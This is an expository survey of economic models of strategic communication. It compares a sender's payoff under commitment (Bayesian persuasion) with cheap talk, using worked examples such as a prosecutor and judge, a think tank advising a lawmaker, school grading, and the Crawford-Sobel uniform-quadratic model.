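If some action is never the sender's favourite, he never recommends it, so fewer conditions have to hold and the probability that they all hold is higher. Commitment therefore has no value for at least a fraction 1/|A|^|A| of all payoff combinations, whatever the prior and the number of states.

With two actions and n states, the sender wants the same action in every state with probability 2/2ⁿ. The receiver complies with probability 1/2 in that case and 1/4 otherwise. The share of felicitous games is therefore exactly 1/4 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 37.5% with two states and 26.6% with five.

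### Many states

As the number of states grows, the share of payoff combinations for which commitment has no value approaches 1/|A|^|A|, because every action is almost certain to be both players' favourite in at least one state. In any single state, a given action is the favourite of both with probability 1/|A|². With three actions and 50 states, the chance that some action is never their joint favourite is at most 3 × (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.8%.

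Suppose that commitment has no value and that, for every action, there is a state in which both players like it best. By the first theorem, some deterministic equilibrium gives the sender his persuasion payoff. This equilibrium must use every action. If it left out a, a committed sender could do better by occasionally revealing a state in which both players like a best. The receiver would then take a, and her other responses would stay the same because the other obedience constraints are slack.

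Since the equilibrium uses every action, the sender can get any action by recommending it. The interim constraint then implies that he gets his favourite action in every state, so the game is felicitous. With many states, therefore, a sender almost never does as well without commitment unless cheap talk already gives him his favourite action in every state.

When there are few states, the sender may fall far short of his ideal outcome and still gain nothing from commitment. For example, if a buyer would lose money on a product even when it works, the seller can't sell it to her with or without commitment.

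Kamenica and Lin present these shares as evidence that a sender can do without commitment even outside knife-edge cases such as identical or exactly opposed payoffs. This is convincing for two actions, where the limit is 1/4. But the limit falls to 1/27 with three actions, 1/256 with four and 1/3125 with five, so when there are more actions, a sender will rarely be able to do without commitment.

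These shares also depend on how we draw the payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Lin proved the result for the case in which all the sender's payoffs come from one distribution and all the receiver's from another, as long as neither distribution puts positive probability on any single value. The shape of the distributions doesn't matter, but every payoff has to be independent of the others. The interests of real advisers and their clients usually overlap or conflict in systematic ways. If their payoffs were identical, for instance, every game would be felicitous. The shares are therefore proportions of possible games, not estimates of how often commitment matters in practice.

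### Compliance doesn't require shared interests

Felicity depends on the prior as well as the players' preferences, so it does not measure how far they agree. For example, the prosecutor's favourite action is conviction in both states, so the judge learns nothing when he asks for it. With a prior of 0.7, she complies because 0.7 − 0.3 > 0. With the same preferences but a prior of 0.3, she refuses because 0.3 − 0.7 < 0.

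The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's advice. She convicts every innocent defendant and decides justly 70% of the time, compared with 100% if she knew the truth. The condition that matters is that she is willing to do what he wants once she knows that he wants it. Kamenica and Lin note that the same condition appears in work by Nemanja Antic, Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh on committees whose projects an outsider can veto. If the condition fails, the outsider blocks any project when all she knows about it is that the committee wants it.

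### Grading students

Few real senders randomize explicitly, but Kamenica and Lin show that a sender can achieve the same effect by treating like cases differently. Their example is a school that grades its students. Each student applies to a different employer, who sees only that student's grade and decides whether to hire her or what job to give her. An attribute is *relevant* if it affects how much an employer values the student or how much the school values placing her. Other attributes, such as handwriting, are irrelevant. A grading scheme is *fair* if students with the same relevant attributes always get the same grade.

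A school that can publicly commit to a grading scheme is a committed sender, while one that grades at its own discretion is engaging in cheap talk. An unfair scheme can produce any mixture of grades among students with the same relevant attributes, so it can serve as a random policy. The first theorem implies that for generic payoffs, the school gains from commitment if and only if its ideal grading scheme is unfair.

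Suppose a class has 40 strong students and 60 weak ones. The school gains 1 for each student who gets a job, and an employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The ideal scheme gives an A to all the strong students and 40 of the weak ones, so that employers are just willing to hire a student with an A. The other 20 weak students get a B and no job, although they are no worse than the 40 weak students who got an A. The school could choose those 40 by something unrelated to ability, such as handwriting. If the school could grade at its discretion, it would give everyone an A and employers would hire nobody.

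If an employer lost only 0.5 by hiring a weak student, the school could give everyone an A and employers would hire them all, since their total payoff would be 40 − 30 > 0. This scheme is fair, and the school doesn't need to commit to it.

Real grading policies usually restrict grades without fixing the whole scheme. The University of Chicago's business school caps the average grade in each course at B+, and its law school fixes the share of students who get each narrow range of marks. A policy like this can't be better for the school than full commitment. So if the school strictly prefers the policy to discretionary grading, it must also prefer full commitment to discretion, which means its ideal scheme must be unfair. In this model, a school that caps its grades to stop itself from inflating them would therefore like to grade unfairly. It may not do so under the cap, because the cap may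 rule out its ideal scheme.

The inference is less secure for actual schools. Kamenica and Lin acknowledge that a school might cap grades because its professors inflate them to avoid complaints, or because a cap helps employers understand what the grades mean. Grades can also motivate students to learn, which the model leaves out. A school could cap grades for any of these reasons even if its ideal scheme was fair.

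The example also shows why the theorem requires a finite number of states. If we treated handwriting as part of the state and allowed a continuum of styles, the ideal scheme would be deterministic, because each student's full description would determine her grade, yet commitment would be just as valuable as before. When there are finitely many states, deterministic policies can reach only a limited number of posteriors, and for generic payoffs the receiver isn't indifferent at any of them. A continuum of states lets deterministic policies reach the posteriors at which the receiver is indifferent. The theorem also requires a finite set of actions.

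### Randomization and efficiency

For generic payoffs, Arieli and colleagues find that a cheap-talk outcome can be Pareto efficient only if it is deterministic. With commitment, an efficient outcome can be slightly more random. They show that an efficient outcome must maximize some weighted sum of the players' payoffs, with the same weights in every state. If two actions occur in one state, both must give the same weighted sum, and with two players this fixes their relative weights. Two actions could occur in a second state only if the same weights also produced a tie there. For generic payoffs, an efficient outcome with two players can therefore randomize in at most one state, and between only two actions.

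The prosecutor's optimal policy with a prior of 0.3 stays within this limit. It convicts all the guilty and randomizes only over the innocent. Convicting an innocent defendant instead of acquitting him raises the prosecutor's payoff by 1 and lowers the judge's by 1, so the two verdicts are equally good if we weight the players equally. Convicting the guilty is best under the same weights, so the outcome is efficient. In the game with four bets, the committed sender randomizes in both states. His policy is inefficient, because both players would do better if the receiver always made a cautious bet on the true state.

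A deterministic outcome can still be inefficient. With a prior of 0.3, the judge acquits everyone in cheap talk, although convicting the guilty would make both her and the prosecutor better off. But in a felicitous game with generic payoffs, the sender's best equilibrium is always efficient, because he gets his favourite action in every state and any other outcome would make him worse off. This holds even for the prosecutor with a prior of 0.7, since acquitting innocent defendants would hurt him.

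## Senders who care only about the receiver's action

Many advisers care what the receiver does but not whether she is right to do it. A salesperson wants the higher commission, a lawyer wants a favourable ruling, and a politician wants to win. Such a sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action a, not on the state, so we can write it as v(a). Economists call these preferences *state-independent*, or say that the sender has *transparent motives*. The prosecutor has such preferences, and he gains nothing from cheap talk when the judge can only convict or acquit. With three or more actions, a sender like him can sometimes gain from it.

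State-independence simplifies the sender's incentive constraint. If one message gives him more than another in some state, it does so in every state, so he never sends the worse one. Every message in use must therefore give him the same expected payoff s:

Σ ρ(a | m) v(a) = s for every m in use,

where the sum runs over actions. Conversely, if every message gives him s, he is willing to send any of them in any state, and so to mix them in whatever proportions an equilibrium requires.

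If no two actions pay the sender equally, cheap talk can therefore affect the receiver's choice only if she randomizes.

### A think tank and a lawmaker

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out what such a sender can achieve. They start with a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank knows which is which, but it always prefers reform 2 to reform 1, and reform 1 to the status quo. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, give the lawmaker these payoffs:

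| | Lawmaker, if reform 1 is good | Lawmaker, if reform 2 is good | Think tank, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Reform 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reform 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Let q be her posterior probability that reform 2 is the good one. She is willing to pass reform 2 if 4q ≥ 3, that is, if q ≥ 3/4, and reform 1 if q ≤ 1/4. With no information, q is 1/2, so she keeps the status quo and the think tank gets 0.

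A committed think tank always says "2" when reform 2 is good. When reform 1 is good, it says "2" with probability 1/3 and "1" with probability 2/3. Overall, it says "2" with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. After hearing "2", the lawmaker believes that reform 2 is good with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, just enough for her to pass it. After "1", she is certain that reform 1 is good. The think tank's expected payoff is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3.

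Without commitment, the think tank would say "2" every time if the lawmaker always followed its advice. But she is indifferent after "2", so she can toss a fair coin between reform 2 and the status quo. Saying "2" is then worth (2 + 0)/2 = 1 to the think tank, the same as saying "1". The think tank is therefore willing to use the same signal policy as before, and the resulting cheap-talk equilibrium gives it 1.

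No equilibrium gives the sender more than 1. If every message were worth more than 1, the lawmaker would have to pass reform 2 with positive probability after each one, so q would always be at least 3/4. That is impossible because the posteriors average to 1/2.

| | Think tank's payoff | Lawmaker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 3 |
| Commitment to full disclosure | 3/2 | 4 |
| Commitment to the optimal policy | 5/3 | 10/3 |
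| Best cheap talk for the think tank | 1 | 10/3 |

The lawmaker gets the same payoff in this equilibrium as under the committed policy, because she receives the same information and is indifferent whenever she tosses the coin. Only the think tank is worse off, with a loss of 2/3.

The coin also makes the outcome inefficient. When reform 2 is good, she keeps the status quo half the time, although passing the reform would give her 1 more and the think tank 2 more. Arieli and colleagues prove that, when the sender's payoffs from the actions all differ and each action is best for the receiver at some belief, a cheap-talk outcome is Pareto efficient only if the receiver always takes the sender's favourite action. Any advice that affects the receiver's choice therefore leads to an inefficient outcome.

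### The two envelopes

The general method uses V(μ), the sender's payoff at posterior μ when the receiver breaks ties in his favor. In the think-tank example, V is 1 when q is at most 1/4, 0 when q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 when q is at least 3/4. At the two jumps, the lawmaker is indifferent and can randomize to give the think tank any payoff between the lower and upper values.

Let τ(μ) be the probability that a signal policy leads to posterior μ. The two payoffs we want to compare are

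persuasion payoff = the maximum over policies of Σ τ(μ) V(μ),

cheap-talk payoff = the maximum over policies of the smallest V(μ) after any message in use.

A committed sender cares about his average payoff across messages, so a message that gives him a high payoff can make up for one that gives him a low payoff. In cheap talk he would always send the message with the higher payoff, so in equilibrium no message he uses can give him a higher payoff than another.

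The persuasion payoff is the value at the prior of V's *concave envelope*, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below V. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that the cheap-talk payoff is the value at the prior of V's *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest quasiconcave function that is nowhere below V. A function is *quasiconcave* if its value at any mixture of two beliefs is at least the smaller of its values at those beliefs.

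With two states, we can draw V as a graph over q. A committed sender can join any two points on the graph with a straight line, and its payoff is the line's height at the prior. The think tank joins the point at q = 0, where V is 1, to the point at q = 3/4, where V is 2. The line has height 1 + 4q/3, which is 5/3 at q = 1/2. In cheap talk the line must be flat, because the sender would never send the message that leads to the lower end of a sloping line. The lawmaker's coin makes a flat line possible by letting the think tank use a point halfway up the jump at q = 3/4, which is as high as the point at q = 0.

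To draw the quasiconcave envelope with two states, Steg and colleagues advise: "Fill up all valleys and look at the skyline." The envelope's value at any prior is the smaller of the highest values of V on each side, counting the prior itself. The think tank can get 1 on the left of 1/2 and 2 on the right, so its cheap-talk payoff is 1. The theorem still holds with three or more states, but there is no such simple picture.

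| Prior probability that reform 2 is good | No information | Cheap talk | Commitment | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The value of commitment rises as the prior approaches 3/4, because a committed think tank can recommend reform 2 more often. The value drops to zero at 3/4, since the lawmaker is then willing to pass reform 2 without advice.

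### Securing a payoff

The cheap-talk formula doesn't require the maximizing policy to be an equilibrium. A policy *secures* a payoff s if V(μ) is at least s after every message. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, for any s above the no-information level, some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender s if and only if some policy secures s.

Full disclosure, for example, secures a payoff of 1 for the think tank, because the lawmaker passes reform 1 after "1" and reform 2 after "2". This is enough to prove that some equilibrium gives the think tank 1. Full disclosure is not itself an equilibrium, because the think tank would always say "2".

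One direction of the theorem is immediate. In an equilibrium where the sender's payoff is s, every message yields s, so V is at least s after each message.

For the other direction, suppose a policy secures s, but one of its messages would give the sender more than s. We move that message's posterior in a straight line towards the prior. V starts above s and ends below it, so it either passes through s or jumps over it. At a jump, the receiver is indifferent between actions and can randomize to give the sender exactly s. We stop at a posterior where the sender's payoff can be exactly s, and repeat this for every other message worth more than s. The shifted messages must now be sent more often so that the posteriors still average to the prior. Every message is now worth s, so the sender is willing to send them in the required proportions.

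Moving a posterior towards the prior makes the message less informative. Under full disclosure, the think tank would always want to say "2", so the message would not be credible. If it also says "2" in a third of the cases where reform 1 is good, the lawmaker becomes unsure enough that she does not always adopt reform 2, and the think tank no longer gains by always saying "2".

A sender can weaken a message that gives him too high a payoff, but weakening a message can't raise a payoff that is too low, so his payoff depends on the worst message he has to send. With a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor can secure a payoff of only 0, because under any policy some message leads to an acquittal. The procedure by Vohra and colleagues for finding the cheap-talk payoff, described earlier, in effect searches for the highest payoff the sender can secure.

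Equilibria that give the sender the same payoff can give the receiver different payoffs. In their general proof, Lipnowski and Ravid move every posterior as close to the prior as they can. In the think tank example, this gives posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4, so the message "1" becomes noisy too, even though it already gave the think tank a payoff of 1. The think tank still gets 1, but the lawmaker's payoff falls from 10/3 to 3, the same as with no advice.

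The sender's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, whereas in the game with four bets he could get only 0 or 1/2. The think tank, for example, can get anything from 0 to 1. It gets 0.6 if the lawmaker has posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 and follows "1" 60% of the time and "2" 30% of the time.

*Supplement to "Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives"* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) proves that the sender can still get any of his equilibrium payoffs by recommending single actions, provided that the receiver may disobey. She takes each action with positive probability when he recommends it. It is an open question whether such recommendations can always reproduce the receiver's payoff as well. The players can reproduce both payoffs if the sender may name two actions, such as "reform 2 or the status quo", and let the receiver choose the probability of each.

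A longer conversation before the decision doesn't raise the sender's highest payoff, though it can help the receiver. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* shows that publicly choosing what to learn before he speaks doesn't help a sender with state-independent preferences either. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), however, such a sender attains his full persuasion payoff by advising repeatedly.

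### Choosing among many reforms

Lipnowski and Ravid extend the example to n reforms whose benefits to the lawmaker are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Passing a reform reduces her payoff by c. Suppose that n = 10, c = 0.7 and reform i is worth i to the think tank. The think tank most wants her to pass reform 10, but she won't, because she expects a benefit of only 0.5 from it, which is less than c.

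She will follow honest advice about which reform in a group is best if the group is large enough. The best of m reforms has an expected benefit of m/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. The think tank therefore needs a group of at least three, and it most prefers the group of reforms 8, 9 and 10. Naming the best of these secures a payoff of 8.

To turn this policy into an equilibrium, the think tank names the best of the three with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one of them at random. The expected benefit of the reform it names is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. She always passes reform 8 when the think tank recommends it, but passes reform 9 only 8/9 of the time and reform 10 only 4/5 of the time, so every recommendation is worth 8 to the think tank.

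If the think tank could commit to naming the best of the three, she would always follow its advice. The think tank would then get 9 on average, so commitment is worth at least 1.

### When commitment is worthless

The general theorem on deterministic policies holds for almost all payoffs, but payoffs that don't depend on the state have measure zero, so the theorem doesn't settle the state-independent case. Lipnowski and Ravid fix the payoffs and vary the prior. With finitely many states and actions, they find that for almost every prior, cheap talk either gives the sender the maximum of V over all beliefs or leaves him strictly worse off than commitment would.

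The proof is geometric. With finitely many actions, the quasiconcave envelope consists of flat regions. Suppose the prior lies inside a flat region of height s, and the sender gets his highest possible payoff, which is more than s, at some other belief μ*. The line from μ* through the prior reaches a belief μ just beyond the prior in the same flat region, so the prior is a mixture of μ and μ*. A committed sender can split the prior between these two beliefs and get at least s at μ and more than s at μ*, so his average payoff is above s.

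Exceptions can occur at the edge of a flat region. Suppose a buyer buys nothing if her probability that a product suits her is below 0.3, the basic version if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the premium version if it is above 0.6. The seller earns 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and she breaks ties in his favor. If her prior is exactly 0.3, he earns 1 by saying nothing and couldn't earn more with commitment, although his ideal payoff is 2. If her prior is 0.29 or 0.31, commitment would increase his expected earnings.

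If the sender's payoffs from the actions all differ, he can get his ideal payoff only when the receiver takes his favourite action after every message. That action must then be her best choice under the prior, so he doesn't need to say anything. Commitment therefore benefits any such sender whose best equilibrium involves influencing her, apart from exceptional priors.

### Advice about more than one thing

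A seller who doesn't care which of his products he sells gets the same payoff from several of the buyer's actions, and he can honestly advise her which product is best. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, consider a seller with two products whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer also has an outside option, and only she knows its value, which is drawn from the same distribution.

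With no advice, the buyer expects each product to be worth 1/2, so she buys with probability 1/2. If the seller tells her which product is better, she expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. He has no reason to lie, since either recommendation gives the same chance of a sale. He can't credibly praise both products, but he can credibly praise one because doing so implicitly criticizes the other.

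Lipnowski and Ravid show that commitment would not help this seller. The chance of a sale equals the buyer's estimate of the value of the product she likes best, and on average that estimate can't exceed 2/3, the expected value of the better product. The seller would prefer a certain sale, but the result for finite games doesn't apply because the states form a continuum.

Commitment does help if the outside option tends to be good. Suppose the probability that it is worth less than x is x². Naming the better product then leads to a sale with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. A seller who could commit to revealing both values would raise this to 1/2, because the sales he gains when the better product is excellent exceed those he loses when it is poor. He needs commitment to do this because he would otherwise always claim that the better product was excellent.

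Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that influential advice is possible even when the sender strongly favours one side. They assume that the state has at least two dimensions, that the receiver's action is her estimate of it, and that the sender's payoff depends continuously on that estimate. In one example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is uniform between 0 and 1, and the network wants its audience to think both are serious. It cares four times as much about the first, so its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the audience's estimates.

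Suppose a line through the centre of the square divides the possible states in two, and the network reports which side the true state is on. For most lines, the network prefers one report to the other. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two reports, which reverses the network's preference. At some angle in between, the network must be indifferent between the reports, so its report is credible.

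In this example, the following reports make the network indifferent:

| Report | Estimate for scandal 1 | Estimate for scandal 2 | Network's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays up scandal 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Plays up scandal 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The audience knows the network is eager to play up the first scandal, so when the network does so, the audience's estimate rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. The network can repeat the procedure within each half of the square to convey more detail. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a sender with a linear payoff, like the network, can reveal almost everything about all but one dimension.

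With one dimension there is no line to rotate, so the sender can only report whether the state is above or below some cutoff. A sender who wants a high estimate always says "above". But a sender can still be credible in one dimension if he benefits when the estimate moves in either direction. Lipnowski and Ravid give the example of a broker who earns fees on trades. He can credibly tell an investor whether she should hold more or less of an asset, because he profits whether she buys or sells.

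The sender does not always gain from influencing the receiver. The network, for example, gets 2.5 whether or not it says anything. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the sender gains from influential talk if his payoff is strictly *quasiconvex*, meaning that any mixture of two different estimates is worth less to him than the better of the two. He loses from such talk if his payoff is strictly quasiconcave.

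In one of their examples, a conviction requires the votes of two groups of jurors, and each group cares about a different aspect of the case. With uniform distributions, the chance of a conviction is a₁a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the jurors' estimates of how strong the case is on each aspect. With no advice, both estimates are 1/2, so the chance is 25%. If a lawyer says which aspect is stronger, the estimates become 2/3 and 1/3, and the chance falls to about 22%. A defence lawyer therefore gains from making this comparison, while a prosecutor with the same information would do better to say nothing.

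Lipnowski and Ravid extend the rotation argument to any game with state-independent sender preferences and at least three states. Every such game has an equilibrium that conveys information, though the information may not change what the receiver does.

### If the sender cares slightly about the state

These equilibria rely on the sender being exactly indifferent between messages, but few senders are completely indifferent to the state. Steg and colleagues examine whether the equilibria still exist when the sender's payoffs change slightly.

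Suppose the think tank gets 2.1 instead of 2 from reform 2 when that reform is good. If the lawmaker still tosses a fair coin after "2", the think tank remains indifferent when reform 1 is good and strictly prefers "2" when reform 2 is good. It already always says "2" in that case, so the same strategies remain an equilibrium.

If the think tank gets 1.9 instead, saying "2" is worth only 0.95 to it when reform 2 is good, so it would rather say "1". The lawmaker could make "2" more attractive by following it more often, but then the think tank would always say "2" when reform 1 is good, so the equilibrium disappears.

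Steg and colleagues show that, with two states, the sender's best payoff always survives some range of small changes like the first one, though no equilibrium that improves on silence survives all of them. In the think-tank example, the payoffs strictly between 0 and 1 are more fragile because they require posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. The think tank must then be indifferent in both states at once, and almost any change to its payoffs prevents this. Steg and colleagues could neither prove nor refute a similar result for three or more states.

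*Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies games with two states in which the receiver has a very weak private signal. The sender keeps his best payoff if he can get it without communicating, or with a message that reveals one of the states for certain. Otherwise the signal lowers his best payoff by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the signal becomes uninformative, whereas a committed sender's loss does.

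Advice about several dimensions can stop influencing the receiver when the sender's bias is uncertain. Steg and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of the influential equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model survives a certain kind of slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had found that if the sender has one of a finite number of possible biases, influential advice is still possible when he has information about more dimensions than there are possible biases. For example, a salesperson may favour either of two companies but know about three products.

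## Continuous actions and the failure of full disclosure

In a finite game with generic payoffs, a sender whose optimal policy is deterministic does not need commitment. This result fails in the best-known model of cheap talk, where the receiver chooses from a continuum of actions. The sender's optimal policy in that model is to report the state, but he needs commitment to carry it out.

### The uniform-quadratic model

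The model is the leading example in Crawford and Sobel's paper. The state ω is uniform between 0 and 1, the action a can be any number in the same range, and the payoffs are

u(a, ω) = −(a − ω)² for the receiver,

v(a, ω) = −(a − ω − b)² for the sender.

The receiver wants her action to match the state, while the sender wants it to exceed the state by a positive amount b, his *bias*. For example, a manager who knows how much money a project needs may want headquarters to spend b more than that.

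The receiver's best action after any message is her posterior mean of ω. She has no other best action, so she never randomizes.

### Why a committed sender would disclose everything

Since the receiver's action is her posterior mean, a − ω averages to zero after every message. The sender's expected loss after message m, which is the average of (a − ω − b)², is therefore Var(ω | m) + b². Averaging over messages gives

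sender's payoff = −E[Var(ω | m)] − b².

The receiver's payoff is the same without the b² term. No policy can reduce that term, because the posterior means always average to 1/2 and so the sender can't raise the receiver's average action. He can only reduce the variance that remains after his message, and full disclosure reduces it to zero. With b = 0.1, his persuasion payoff is −0.01.

Without commitment, a sender who expects the receiver to believe him will exaggerate the state. In state 0.5 he wants the action 0.6, so he claims that the state is 0.6. He would exaggerate in every state except 1, the highest state, so full disclosure violates the interim incentive constraint almost everywhere.

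The receiver can't solve the problem by discounting the sender's claims. If she subtracts 0.1 from every claim, he will add 0.2. Whatever language they use, if his messages revealed the state, he would send the message for a higher state.

### Deriving the equilibria

Suppose the receiver takes action a after one message and a higher action a′ after another. The sender prefers whichever action is closer to ω + b, so he sends the message that leads to a′ when ω + b is above the midpoint of a and a′. Higher states therefore lead to higher actions, and the states that lead to any one action form an interval.

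The number of intervals is finite because the actions for neighbouring intervals are at least 2b apart. At the boundary t between two neighbouring intervals, the sender is indifferent between the two actions, so t + b lies halfway between them. The receiver takes the lower action only in states below t, so that action is at most t and therefore at least b below the midpoint. The higher action is the same distance above the midpoint. Wolitzky proves a similar result for a wider class of payoffs.

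Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, …, t_N = 1. The receiver's action in each interval is its midpoint, so the sender is indifferent at the boundary tᵢ if

tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the sender's advice becomes less precise as the state rises. These conditions are also sufficient for an equilibrium, because the sender prefers the lower action when the state is below a boundary and the higher action when it is above.

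If the first interval has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. L is positive only if

b < 1/(2N(N − 1)).

Two intervals therefore require b < 1/4, three require b < 1/12, and four require b < 1/24.

A bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals. Their lengths are L and L + 0.4, so L is 0.3. The sender says "low" if the state is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

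The variance within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, so the average variance that remains is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031. Adding b² gives the sender a loss of about 0.041:

| With b = 0.1 | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | −0.093 | −0.083 |
| Best cheap talk (two intervals) | −0.041 | −0.031 |
| Commitment (full disclosure) | −0.010 | 0 |

The value of commitment to the sender is about 0.031, and the receiver loses the same amount when the sender cannot commit. She would therefore prefer a sender who can commit, unlike the judge in the courtroom example, who gains nothing from the prosecutor's optimal policy.

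### Which equilibrium the players reach

Crawford and Sobel show that before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Once he knows the state, he may prefer a different one. In state 0.4 he wants the action 0.5, which babbling would give him, whereas "high" leads to 0.65.

Wolitzky describes a test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel that supports the two-interval equilibrium. An equilibrium passes if a sender in state 0 would not want to reveal the state even if he could prove it. The receiver has little reason to doubt a sender who admits to the lowest state, because the sender is biased upwards. Under babbling, the receiver takes the action 0.5 but the sender in state 0 wants 0.1, so he would rather reveal the state and get 0. In the two-interval equilibrium he gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so he would not reveal it.

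### How the loss depends on the bias

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give a formula for the average variance that remains with N intervals:

1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3.

In this model, that is also the value of commitment when N is the largest number of intervals the bias allows:

| Bias b | Most intervals | Persuasion payoff | Cheap-talk payoff | Value of commitment |
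|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.0900 | −0.1733 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.0400 | −0.1008 | 0.0608 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.0100 | −0.0408 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | −0.0025 | −0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | −0.0001 | −0.0034 | 0.0033 |

Cheap talk improves only slowly as the players' interests converge. When b is small, the value of commitment is about b/3, while the bias itself reduces a committed sender's payoff by only b². At b = 0.01, the sender loses about 33 times as much from being unable to commit as from the disagreement. Even the best mediator would help only a little, reducing the receiver's loss at b = 0.1 from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

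### Why the finite argument breaks down

The proof for finite games works because a committed sender can add a few lies without changing what the receiver does. It fails with continuous actions, because every lie then changes what she does.

Suppose a committed sender with b = 0.1 discloses everything, except that in a small fraction ε of the cases where the state is 0.5 he claims it is 0.6. He does the same throughout a narrow range of states around 0.5, always adding 0.1. The lie has two effects:

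- When he lies in state 0.5, he gets the action he wants, so his loss falls from 0.01 to 0. Since he lies in a fraction ε of these cases, he gains 0.01ε on average.
- The receiver now knows that "0.6" is sometimes a lie, so she lowers her response by about 0.1ε. In state 0.6, where he wants 0.7, his loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.01 + 0.02ε.

The sender loses twice as much from the lie as he gains, however small ε is. If the receiver could choose only multiples of 0.1, she would still respond to "0.6" with 0.6 when ε was small, and the sender would get the gain without the loss.

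Under full disclosure, a receiver who knows that the state is 0.6 strictly prefers the action 0.6 to any other. But 0.599 is worse by only 0.000001, and actions closer to 0.6 are worse by even less. In a finite game, a strict preference means that every other action is worse by at least some fixed amount, so a small enough lie can't change her choice, but with a continuum of actions there is no such amount.

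### From a grid to a continuum

The uniform-quadratic model has infinitely many states and actions. To isolate the role of the actions, Kamenica and Lin keep the quadratic payoffs but use only two equally likely states, 0 and 1. If b is at most 1/2, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because a sender in state 0 prefers action 0 to action 1. If b is above 1/2, he would claim that the state is 1. Full disclosure is still the only optimal policy when the receiver can choose any number between 0 and 1, so the sender benefits from commitment but not from randomization.

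They then restrict the receiver to the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, where n is even. The finite theorem applies again, and a committed sender with b above 1/2 gains from randomizing. If b = 1 and n = 10, his best policy is to report the wrong state 5% of the time. The receiver's posterior probability of state 1 is then 0.05 after "low" and 0.95 after "high", so she is indifferent between 0 and 0.1 in the first case and between 0.9 and 1 in the second. She breaks ties in his favour, so she chooses 0.1 after "low" and 1 after "high". Her average action rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and his payoff from −1 to −0.95.

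On a finer grid he has less to gain from ties:

| Actions available, with b = 1 | Gain from randomization | Value of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Steps of 1/10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Steps of 1/100 | 0.005 | 0.255 |
| Any number from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The theorem holds on every grid because both gains are positive. But as the grid gets finer, the gain from randomization shrinks to zero while the value of commitment stays above 0.25. Kamenica and Lin defend their focus on finite sets as more realistic, and a budget is indeed a whole number of cents. With a grid that fine, however, one can infer little from the theorem about how much commitment is worth.

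The paper does not extend the theorem to infinite sets. Its definition of "generic" uses Lebesgue measure, which has no straightforward counterpart when there are infinitely many payoffs. With a continuum of states, as in the grading example with handwriting, the theorem can fail even if there are only finitely many actions.

A continuum of actions doesn't always make commitment valuable. Wolitzky points out that full disclosure can be an equilibrium if the states are far enough apart, because the sender then can't exaggerate by just a little. With b = 0.1 and the six states 0, 0.2, …, 1, the smallest exaggeration would make the action 0.1 too high for the sender instead of 0.1 too low, so he gains nothing. With seven equally spaced states over the same range, it would make the action only 0.067 too high, so he would rather exaggerate and full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium.

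### When the receiver can't correct for the bias

In the uniform-quadratic model, a receiver who learns the sender's favourite action can subtract the sender's bias, b, to find her own. Real advice is often harder to correct. A patient can learn which treatment her doctor prefers without learning which one she would prefer if she knew what he knows.

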